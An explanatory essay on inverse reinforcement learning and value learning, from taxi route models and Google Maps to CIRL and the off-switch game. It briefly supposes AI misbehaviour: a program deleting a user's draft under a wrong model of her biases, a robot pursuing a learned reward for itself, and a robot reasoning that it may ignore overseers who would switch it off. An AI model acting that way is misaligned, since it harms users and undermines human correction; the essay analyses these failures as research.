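### Twenty-five taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues built the method to model how drivers choose routes. They collected GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours. A program fitted the records to a map of the Pittsburgh area with over 300,000 road segments and split them into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30 percent of these as too short, too noisy or too circular, trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403 trips. They described each path by 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. To reduce computation, they compared each trip only with a limited set of reasonably good paths.

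Each model received the start and end of a trip and predicted the route:

| Model | Average share of the route's distance predicted | Trips with at least 90% of the distance predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Turn-by-turn Boltzmann model | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| The same, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

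The maximum entropy model correctly predicted an average of 78.8 percent of each route's distance, though Rawat and Rust describe this as correctly predicting nearly 80 percent of paths. By the stricter count, it got about half the trips nearly right. Assuming that drivers take the fastest route gets 72.4 percent, so learning what drivers want added about six points, one of which came from the choice between the two exponential models. The maximum entropy model had a larger lead over the other in the probability it gave to the routes drivers took, with an average log-probability of −6.85 against −7.91. This is a tougher test, because a model can find the most likely route and still misjudge how often drivers depart from it.

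Because the method yields probabilities, it can also be used to guess a driver's destination from the route so far. A car heading west is probably not going somewhere in the east, since its route would then be very inefficient. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), the same group used the taxi data to predict the next turn, the route and the destination. However, the model uses one set of weights for all 25 drivers, so it describes their collective preferences rather than those of any individual driver.

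### Neural networks, and which rewards survive a change

Up to this point, a designer still had to choose the features. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a neural network to compute the reward, which could then be a complicated, nonlinear function of the inputs. The maximum entropy gradient suits this approach because the difference between observed and expected visits to a state shows whether the reward there should rise or fall, and ordinary neural network training can adjust the network's weights accordingly.

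Calculating expected visits still requires a model of the environment and solving the planning problem again after each adjustment of the reward, which is impractical for a robot arm with continuous joint angles. Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel addressed both problems in *Guided Cost Learning* (2016). As Rawat and Rust explain, the method estimates the expected counts from trial runs of the robot's current policy. That policy produces some paths too often and others too rarely, so the method corrects for this by weighting each path by the exponential of its reward, divided by the policy's probability of producing that path. It also improves the policy only a little between adjustments of the reward, instead of finding the best policy each time.

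Later in 2016, Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon went a step further from rewards. Their method, *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), or GAIL, tries to match how often the expert takes each action in each state. An exact match would be useless with a limited set of recordings, because it would forbid every situation that the expert happened not to meet. GAIL instead trains two neural networks against each other. One, the discriminator D, estimates the probability that a state and action came from the expert and not from the learner. The other is the learner's policy π, which gets rewarded when the discriminator mistakes its behaviour for the expert's:

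min over π, max over D of E_expert[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

The last term favours policies with high entropy H. GAIL needs no model of the environment, only recordings of the expert and the ability to try things out. It produces a policy, but its discriminator is a poor source of rewards. If d_E and d_π are the frequencies of a state and action for the expert and the learner, the best discriminator is D = d_E/(d_E + d_π). When the learner has fully succeeded, D is one half everywhere, so a reward based on it doesn't favour any action over another. Before that point, D depends on how the environment moves the expert between states.

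Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Levine tried to get a reusable reward back in 2018 with adversarial IRL, or AIRL. They split the discriminator's score for a step from state s to state s′ into two parts:

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The h terms are known as *potential shaping*. When they are summed along a path with discounting, they cancel except for −h at the starting state, so they cannot change which policy is best. They can therefore absorb the part of the score that reflects the environment's dynamics, leaving g as the estimated reward. In a test that Rawat and Rust describe, researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant". The policy that GAIL had trained failed completely, while an agent with AIRL's reward learned a new crawling gait.

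The guarantee behind AIRL covers only cases where each action's outcome is certain and the true reward depends only on the state. If the reward also depends on the action, as when fuel costs money, changes in h can offset changes in g, so the split between them is no longer unique. Guided cost learning also returns a cost function that another agent could use, but it has no comparable way to separate what the expert wants from how the environment works, a problem economists also face.

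### The economists' route to the same formula

Economists had arrived at the exponential formula from the opposite assumption, that nobody makes mistakes. Rawat and Rust trace it to Daniel McFadden's 1973 work on single choices. John Rust extended that work in 1987 to sequences of choices, using *dynamic discrete choice* models. In these models, each action has a value Q(s, a) that an outsider can calculate, plus a shock ε(a) that only the decision maker sees. The decision maker always picks the action with the largest total. A driver might choose a slower road, for example, because it passes a bakery and she wants bread that day.

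If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for the largest of many random quantities, the probability of an action is

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b))

which machine learning researchers call the *softmax*. For the two roads, the driver goes the fast way unless the slow road's shock exceeds the fast road's by more than two minutes' worth of cost. The difference between two Gumbel draws follows a logistic curve, so with a cost of 0.5 per minute the probability is 1/(1 + e^−1), or 73 percent, as before.

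The agreement extends to whole sequences of choices, and Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves it step by step. A person who values entropy chooses action probabilities q to maximise Σ_a q_a Q(s, a) + H(q), and the highest attainable value is log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)). A person with Gumbel shocks that average zero expects the best of the totals Q(s, a) + ε(a) to be worth log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)) too. Both therefore obey the same "soft" version of Bellman's equation:

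V(s) = log Σ_a exp[ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Discounting gives the equation only one solution. The same rewards therefore lead to the same probabilities for every action, and no amount of recorded behaviour can show which of the two people we are watching. Bayesian IRL uses a slightly different model, because Q* describes someone who may make a mistake now but expects to act perfectly from the next step on.

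Both explanations predict exactly the same behaviour, but they differ on whether a navigation assistant that always chooses the 10-minute road would help the driver. If the slow trips were mistakes, the assistant saves the driver an average of 0.27 × 2 minutes, or about 32 seconds a trip. If the driver had private reasons for them, free choice was worth log(e^−5 + e^−6) ≈ −4.69 on average, while the fast road alone is worth −5. The assistant then leaves the driver worse off by 0.31, the equivalent of about 38 seconds of driving.

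Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own choices, which is a fair objection to reading maximum entropy IRL as psychology. They mention an alternative interpretation by Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay, who treat the entropy term as the effort of learning about the options, but it covers only one-off choices. Most engineers use the softmax because it is convenient and fits noisy data. It assumes that departures from the best option are random and become rarer as the stakes rise. A driver who is always wrong about the traffic on one bridge breaks that assumption.

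### Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), by Matt Barnes and colleagues at Google, describes the largest test of these ideas, again with drivers. The team modelled the world's roads as an MDP with about 200 million states and trained on 110 million trips from a two-week period, with another 10 million for validation. Training the final model, whose reward function has 360 million parameters, took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor.

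The main practical reason to learn a reward rather than a policy was the number of destinations. A policy would need different turns for every destination, so its size would grow with the square of the number of roads. A reward can stay the same for every destination, so Google can compute it once for each road, store the results and use an ordinary search program to find the best route.

The main result is a 16 to 24 percent relative improvement in route quality, meaning the share of trips for which the recommended route exactly matches the driver's. For cars worldwide, recommending the fastest route matched 38.9 percent of trips, a version with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads matched 42.8 percent, and the learned reward matched 49.6 percent. The 24 percent improvement is for mopeds and other two-wheelers, where matches rose from 44.8 to 55.6 percent, but only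 in nine test cities. For cars, overlap with the driver's route, which gives credit for near misses, rose less than exact matches did, from 69.1 to 72.1 percent.

Most of the gain came from giving every road segment its own adjustable reward. For cars in the test cities, the hand-tuned penalties matched 42.7 percent of trips. A reward based on general road features matched 45.5 percent, a neural network 46.3 percent, individual rewards for each segment 49.3 percent, and the network and individual rewards together 50.3 percent. The individual rewards capture drivers' preferences, but they also correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a good road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned to cancel the penalty. This improves directions, but it mixes preferences with map corrections, and a correction for one street doesn't help on a newly built one.

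The trips are also ambiguous evidence. Google recorded them while people were using the app's navigation, so some of what the model learned must come from the app's earlier suggestions. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that, despite their filtering, the model will learn some rewards that do not reflect what users really want. The study measures how well the model's routes match the ones people took, but does not report whether people were happier with the new routes.

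Barnes and colleagues also found a way to combine the methods of the previous twenty years. Their algorithm assumes that a driver weighs all possible paths for the next H steps and takes the single best route after that. With H = 0 it becomes maximum margin planning, with H = 1 Bayesian IRL, and with unlimited H maximum entropy IRL. Ten steps worked best, and they suggest this may be because people plan roughly this way. The accuracy figures are weak evidence for that. The algorithm reached 50.3 percent, against 50.1 for maximum entropy and 49.9 for Bayesian IRL, with a significance threshold of 0.122 rather than the usual 0.05. Its clearer benefit is that training ran 70 percent faster than with maximum entropy.

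In August 2026, Rawat and Rust still described this as the largest published application of IRL. Some newer work is smaller but relies more heavily on the inferred reward. In a 2026 study that they review, Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang applied adversarial IRL (AIRL) to readers of serialised fiction, using the text of the chapters as part of the state. Paying for a chapter is an action with a cost, so AIRL's original guarantee does not apply. Lee and colleagues supplied the missing reference point by assuming that a reader who quits gets zero reward from then on. They used the estimated rewards to predict how readers would respond to different pricing, including free access for those willing to wait. According to Rawat and Rust, a model estimated only on the control group of a field experiment accurately predicted how behaviour changed in the treatment group.

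## 2015 to 2026: when people err systematically

Suppose that the 10-minute road from the last section crosses a bridge, and that the driver wrongly believes the bridge is always jammed. She takes the 12-minute road on 90 percent of her trips. To fit her choices, a maximum entropy model whose only feature is travel time has to make the slower road nine times as likely as the faster one. This requires a bonus of about 1.1 for each extra minute rather than a penalty, since e^(2 × 1.1) ≈ 9. Under this model, the driver prefers longer trips, and an assistant that relied on it would look for the longest route.

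Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes, but it assumes that people choose the best option more often than any other. Many human errors violate this assumption. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model can predict the next cigarette very well and still be wrong about what the smoker values. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month before the deadline and misses it anyway. She may have wanted to finish early and underestimated the work, or she may have wanted to finish even later and overestimated it. A model that treats her mistake as noise cannot choose between these explanations, although a person familiar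 with graduate students could.

### Temptation on the way to the café

Evans and colleagues tried to infer people's preferences and errors together. The errors included false beliefs, as with the bridge, and *hyperbolic discounting*, a standard model of temptation and procrastination that divides a reward d steps away by 1 + kd.

With k = 1 and delays measured in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so a person takes $100 now instead. But $100 in 30 days is worth 100/31 = $3.23 today and $110 in 31 days is worth 110/32 = $3.44, so the same person plans to wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100. The discount factor in an MDP cannot produce this reversal, because it shrinks a reward by the same proportion for every day of delay.

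In the study's main example, Alice walks towards a vegetarian café by the shortest path, which passes a doughnut shop, and she ends up eating doughnuts. Another branch of the doughnut chain was closer to where she started. Her walk was therefore a bad plan whether she wanted doughnuts or the café. It makes sense if Alice is what Evans and colleagues call *naive*, meaning she doesn't foresee how her own priorities will shift.

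Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 to Alice and the café 20. The nearer doughnut shop is three steps away, the second is four and the café is six. At the start, again with k = 1, the best doughnut is worth 10/4 = 2.5 and the café 20/7 ≈ 2.9, so Alice sets off for the café. At the door of the second shop, the doughnut is worth 10 and the café, still two steps away, only 20/3 ≈ 6.7. Her failure also shows that the café is worth between 17.5 and 30 to her, because below that range she would have gone straight to the nearer shop, and above it she would have walked past the second one.

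A *sophisticated* person foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Evans and colleagues wrote both kinds of person as short programs and used Bayes' theorem to infer the rewards, the beliefs, the value of k, the amount of noise and the type of person from the observed steps. In one test, a walker ended up at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, by the longer route. A model without time inconsistency infers that the walker prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise. The new model gave a 59 percent probability that the walker prefers the café, because the detour looks like an effort to avoid temptation.

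Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54 percent also thought the walker preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so the group may have been evenly split. The walker was fictional, so nobody could check either answer against a real preference. When other participants wrote their own explanations of Alice's walk, they mentioned temptation less often than a false belief (she didn't know the nearer shop was open) or a preference for the second shop. All three explain a short walk on a map about equally well.

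If an observer knows how a person errs, the errors can even make the person's preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person moves away from a hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger, so an observer can't tell which one is. An optimist risks the hole and heads for the larger reward. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), by Cassidy Laidlaw and Stuart Russell, proves a related result for yes-or-no decisions. Greater uncertainty makes it easier to identify how someone trades one type of mistake against the other, even if the person doesn't decide optimally.

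But a wrong model of human error can be worse than none. Shah and colleagues point out that a program that attributed the student's missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing. It might then delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

### Unlimited data

Paul Christiano, who later helped to develop training from human feedback, argued in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015) that even unlimited data on people's behaviour would not be enough to reveal their errors. He imagined a researcher with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The researcher must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano called this the "easy" version of the problem and thought it was still far from solved.

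Christiano's reason is that the table already predicts everything the person will do, and a perfect prediction of behaviour only allows perfect imitation. To do better than the person, a machine has to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. In most of machine learning, a model is better if it predicts better, but here a model in which the smoker's habit is a mistake and one in which it is a desire predict the same behaviour. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair". He also doubted that cognitive science would settle the matter, because the best answer to what the human brain optimises may be something like reproductive success, which is not what people want an assistant to maximise for them.

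### Every reward fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this worry into theorems. They describe a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including all the person's biases. If π is the person's policy, then

p(R) = π

The observer knows the policy π completely and wants to find the planner p and the reward function R. The first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always returns π, which works for any R, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

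In the two rooms, someone presses green in A and red in B. At least five explanations fit:

| How the person chooses | What the person wants | What a helper would do |
|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead and picks the best | To be in B | Take them to B |
| Follows a habit | Nothing | Anything |
| Picks the best immediate reward | To press green in A and red in B | Press those buttons, whatever they do |
| Picks the worst immediate reward | Not to press green in A or red in B | Press the other button each time |
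| Plans ahead and picks the worst | Not to be in B | Keep them in A |

The first explanation is the sensible one. The middle three are what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs, and the last is the sensible one with both parts reversed. Watching the person in new circumstances does not help here, although it does reduce the ambiguity when we know that they act optimally. Suppose an electrician swaps the wiring and the person switches buttons to get to B. Someone who wants to be in B would do that, but so would someone who hates B and always picks the worst plan. The habit explanation also still fits if we add the new behaviour to the list of habits.

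An agent that knows nothing about the reward might at least try to limit the damage. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how little it can do. The *regret* of a policy is the value it loses compared with the best policy for the true reward. Whatever policy the agent chooses, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward:

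max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

To see why, take the reward with the largest gap M between its best and worst policies. Under that reward, the agent's policy falls short of the best by some amount x. If we reverse the sign of the reward, the worst policy becomes the best, and the agent's policy falls short by M − x. Either x or M − x must be at least M/2.

For example, suppose the reward for being in each room is between −1 and 1, the agent starts in A, and the discount factor is 0.9. If A is worth −1 and B is worth 1, moving to B gives −1 + 9 = 8 and staying gives −10, so staying has a regret of 18, the largest possible. An agent that knows neither reward can limit its expected regret to 9 by tossing a coin between staying and moving, and no strategy can guarantee less.

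### Why simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit the evidence, also fails. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output.

No explanation can be much shorter than the policy, since applying the planner to the reward produces the policy. The degenerate pairs come close to this minimum. The habit explanation needs only the policy and an instruction to ignore the reward, and the other two need only the policy and an instruction to pick the largest or smallest number. This is true even if the shortest way to compute someone's behaviour uses their real desires and biases, because the habit explanation can include that whole calculation as its recipe for the habit while attributing no desires to the person.

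The reversed explanation differs from the sensible one by only two minus signs, so the two are about equally simple. Even if simplicity somehow excluded the degenerate pairs, it could not be used to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is *more* complex than the degenerate ones, and they support this with examples. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to give the size of every such bias in every situation. Behaviour alone doesn't supply that information, because someone has to decide what the unbiased price would have been.

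Program length depends on the programming language, which is an obvious objection to the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that in a suitably odd language the true explanation could be the single character "0" and all the others could be enormously long. They therefore restrict the theorem to "reasonable" languages, in which simple operations such as reversing a sign or ignoring an input add little length. Ordinary programming languages easily qualify. Someone could design a language that favours the true explanation, but only if they already knew it, so simplicity still can't be used to find it.

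Other measures of simplicity do no better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the habit explanation, which runs as fast as the policy. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours a reward of zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours a planner that picks the action with the largest immediate reward. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs but still admit mixtures of them.

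The meaning of "reasonable" matters more when the word describes the explanation we want to find. Armstrong and Mindermann use it for an explanation that fits human judgements about rationality, and they say that a formal definition would probably already solve the problem. But those judgements vary. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their answers after hearing an argument for the other side. There may be no single correct way to divide a person's behaviour into wants and mistakes. The theorems hold even if there isn't, but any method for getting round them needs such a division.

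### What has to be added

People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that do not come from observing behaviour, and call these *normative assumptions*. They compare this to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is.

Such assumptions might come from how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls. Either she wants to win money and is going by the odds, or she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him and believes his confidence. The two rewards are exact opposites, but they lead to the same action. If Alice were a program, we could check whether she calculates the odds or studies Bob's behaviour, provided the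 labels in the program mean what they appear to mean. With a human brain, most of the difficulty is working out what the "labels" mean.

Shah and colleagues tested whether rewards could be learned under a few weaker assumptions. They trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planning, including any biases, and then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the observed behaviour. They assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way on similar tasks. That assumption is not enough by itself, because a person who always picks the worst plan is also consistent. One version therefore also learned from tasks where the reward was known. The other started with a network trained to plan optimally and adjusted it to fit the data, on the assumption that people are not too far from optimal.

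The demonstrators were simulated. They moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards. Some were naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, some looked only a few steps ahead, and some were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each came in a version with random noise and one without, as did an optimal planner, which makes 12 in all. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an agent obtained by planning with the inferred rewards:

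| Method | Average of 12 demonstrators | Naive discounter | Naive discounter with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal behaviour | 67.0% | 86.4% | 52.8% |
| Network trained on Boltzmann behaviour | 79.7% | 74.4% | 77.3% |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 89.5% | 91.1% | 98.5% |
| Learned planner, optimal starting point | 86.4% | 87.5% | 75.8% |
| Learned planner, neither | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
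| Exact planner, no learning | 71.9% | 96.1% | 47.7% |

Learning the bias worked better on average than making either standard assumption. But the method recovered almost nothing when it had neither known rewards nor an optimal starting point, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems.

The last row shows that, for every biased demonstrator without noise, an exact planner that made no allowance for the bias did better than either learned planner. The network only approximates planning, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. The exact planner failed badly once there was noise, with 8.7 percent for the noisy optimal demonstrator. The grids also made the task easier, because a biased walker who eventually reaches the best square still reveals where it is. Shah and colleagues recommend combining learning from data with what psychologists already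 know about human biases. That seems right, but it leaves open what to do about biases that nobody has described.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) replace a description of the errors with stated upper limits on how much value each of several imperfect demonstrators loses. Their method keeps every reward function that respects all the limits. In the two rooms, a person who starts in A, moves to B and stays there loses 9 times the difference in reward if A is the better room. A stated limit of 2 therefore rules out any reward function that favours A by more than about 0.22. Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set of possible reward functions, and Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that with varied enough demonstrators it can shrink to the right set even if none of them is close to optimal. But the limits have to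 be true, and they are normative assumptions, which no one can check by observing behaviour.

### People who are still learning, and people who look only a little way ahead

Some errors are systematic but temporary. A film fan may try several genres before she discovers that she likes thrillers, and a recommendation system that treats her early choices as preferences will misjudge her tastes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves what an observer can infer about preferences in such cases, but it includes no experiments.

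If the observer assumes only that the learner's average loss per step falls to zero, the observer can easily find the best action by guessing that it was the learner's last one. Over the whole period, this guess loses at most slightly more than the learner does. The observer still can't determine the rest of the reward, as in the example of the two rooms.

The observer can do much better if the learner's choices settle into the Boltzmann pattern. The observer counts how often the learner takes each action and uses the logarithms of those frequencies as rewards, up to a constant, much as the driver's penalty per minute was inferred earlier from the split between two roads. The film fan's early experiments matter less as the record of her choices grows. The observer must know how noisy those choices are, and the approach works only because her mistakes fade, whereas a smoker who wishes to quit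 may go on smoking for forty years.

Other errors come from not thinking far enough ahead, and how far people think depends on the situation. Google's route model gave every driver the same planning horizon of ten steps. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, let the horizon vary from moment to moment. They trained several policies on one shared reward. Each policy adds up rewards explicitly over a different number of steps and uses a rough estimate for everything later. A further network sets each policy's weight in each situation.

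The data came from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated motorway. Kim, Jeong and colleagues measured how often each method's most likely action was the one that the person took, in episodes they had held back from training:

| Method | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial IRL with unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed planning depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
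| Depth constant within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depth varying with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

The third and fourth rows give the fairest comparison because those two models are the same size. Letting the depth vary within an episode added three to four points. Direct imitation still predicted people best, as expected, because it is trained only to predict what they do.

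The new method predicted people better, but its estimate of what they wanted was not very different. Its rewards correlated with those from ordinary adversarial IRL at about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, while repeated runs of the new method agreed with each other only slightly better, at about 0.80 and 0.87. Nobody knows the participants' true rewards, so the study can't show which estimate is closer. This is Christiano's difficulty in practice, because the accuracy figures measure how well a model predicts people, not whether it has correctly separated their wants from their limits.

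### Narrow tasks and whole values

Rohin Shah, the lead author of the study on learned biases, republished Christiano's essay in a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. In the series, *ambitious value learning* means trying to infer a person's values so completely that a machine could safely optimise for them without limit. *Narrow value learning* aims only to learn what someone wants on a particular task.

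Christiano thought the narrow version already worked for tasks where people act roughly rationally and a simple error model is roughly right, such as driving from one place to another. He did not expect it to work for designing a city or running a company. By the time the study on learned biases appeared, Shah had lost most of his optimism about ambitious value learning. He doubted anyone would need a perfect account of a person's values, and preferred systems that start with an adequate understanding and keep learning as they work. He expected the impossibility theorem to be a problem only in theory.

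The problem occurs even in a task as narrow as the driver's, but a narrow task makes the mistake easier to find. Someone can measure the traffic on the bridge or ask the driver why she avoids it, and in the meantime a bad guess delays her by a few minutes. With a city plan, there may be no such check until the city is built.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to the goal of learning a reward function. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, often on the spot. A reward function gives every outcome a single number, which implies that a person can always say how much of one value they would give up for another. Someone torn between caring for a parent and taking a job abroad may be unable to say. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that learning a reward suits only narrow tasks on which people are willing to make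 these trade-offs. To model human error, they suggest *resource rationality*, the assumption that people make good use of limited time and brainpower, which would restrict the mistakes a model can attribute to them. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered this idea, but thought it extremely difficult to apply and noted that it assumes human goals are roughly those of evolution.

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) partly answer the objection about values in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method learns a separate reward for each named value, then a set of weights for each person. They tested it on simulated firefighters and on route choices in a road network modelled on Shanghai. The separate rewards and weights show which values lie behind a decision, and they let the method represent two people who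 understand safety the same way but care about it to different degrees. But the method still adds the weighted values up to a single number, so it assumes the exchange rates between values that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt.

They propose that a general-purpose assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate, instead of maximising its user's preferences. A good assistant presumably wouldn't order more cigarettes for someone who is trying to quit, however regularly that person smokes. Its developers would still have to learn those standards from people, who can be wrong about them too.

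## 2016 to 2018: from watching people to asking them

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people pursue their own reward, as they would if nobody were watching. That was true of the taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who were only trying to get across town. But someone who wants a machine's help has better options than acting as usual, such as explaining what they want or correcting the machine's first attempt.

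*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a person who makes coffee while a robot watches. Making a cup efficiently is a poor lesson, because it doesn't show the robot where the backup supplies are or what to do if someone leaves the pot on the heating plate too long. A simpler flaw is that a robot that learned the person's reward and adopted it would try to get coffee for itself. The designer can easily fix this by giving the robot the permanent aim of maximising the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be.

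### A game with one shared reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn this into a game for two players, a human and a robot. It resembles an MDP, except that both players act and the reward depends on an extra quantity θ, which stands for what the person wants. The human knows θ. The robot has only a prior over its possible values. At every step both players receive the same reward

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

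where a_H and a_R are their two actions, and each sees what the other did. The robot can earn more by learning θ, and the human can earn more by helping it learn. As Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, put it, the human has an incentive to behave informatively. The designer doesn't need a separate reward for teaching.

An example from the 2016 paper shows why a good teacher might not act like an expert. A person and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple 1 − θ, and at the start the robot treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The person makes two items, in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

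Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person likes staples slightly more. If the person ignores the robot and makes two staples, they are worth 1.02. The robot can infer only that θ is below one half, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the person makes one of each instead, they are worth 1, and the robot infers that both kinds matter about equally. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51. The person's own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more.

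One of each leads to a total of 51 whatever θ is, while two staples lead to 92(1 − θ). One of each is the better demonstration when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55, but an expert would choose it only when θ is exactly 0.5. So if a robot assumes that people demonstrate as experts, those who want to help it have a reason to stop doing so, which makes its model of their behaviour wrong.

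Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulation. A program playing the human steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the time, and the robot then continued alone from a random square. The robot learned by maximum entropy IRL. An expert demonstration went straight to the best square and stayed there, whereas a teaching demonstration also visited other good areas. Over 500 randomly chosen reward functions, teaching led to significantly better results on all three measures, including how much value the robot lost by not knowing the reward. But the program knew exactly how the robot learned, which a real teacher would have to guess.

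Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot needs nothing from the past except its current belief about θ. This makes these games much easier to solve than most two-player games with private information, but they still take a lot of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced that computation by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational.

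### Letting people switch the robot off

In 2017 the same group analysed how the shared reward can also give a robot a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot announces the plan and waits, a person who knows what they want will stop the plan if it is bad and allow it if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

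The argument depends on the robot being uncertain and the person being a good judge. If the robot is sure the plan is worth 10, it gains nothing by waiting. If the person judges wrongly a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot does better to ignore anyone who is wrong more than 40 percent of the time.

Leike and colleagues object that a designer still has to specify the prior over reward functions. In the office supplies example, every θ between 0 and 1 makes at least one of the two products worth having, so the robot can never learn from the person's behaviour that they want neither, perhaps because they have run out of drawer space. The designer no longer has to specify the right reward, but still has to write down a list that includes it, with sensible probabilities.

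### Building houses in Minecraft

For years, researchers could solve these games only when there were very few possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used a version of Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things out of blocks. A person and an AI assistant build a house together, but only the person sees the blueprint. Each correct block that either of them places or removes earns 1 point, and each mistake loses 1. The goal is one of more than 10^400 possible blueprints, whereas earlier work had fewer than 20 possible goals.

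A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, probably because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. A neural network predicts which type of block belongs at each location and what the person will do next. A search procedure based on AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go, uses these predictions to try out sequences of actions before the assistant acts.

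Training also needs a simulated person for the assistant to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions with five people and compared eight behavioural models. The two based on nearly optimal behaviour, one of them close to Boltzmann rationality, predicted people's actions badly, and the assistants trained with them were the worst. The best model combined imitation of the recordings with some planning. The person it simulated needed 245 block actions when working alone and 179 with AssistanceZero, which built 26 percent of the house. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built 3 percent and saved only about four actions.

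Sixteen real people then built houses with each kind of help. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that it learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

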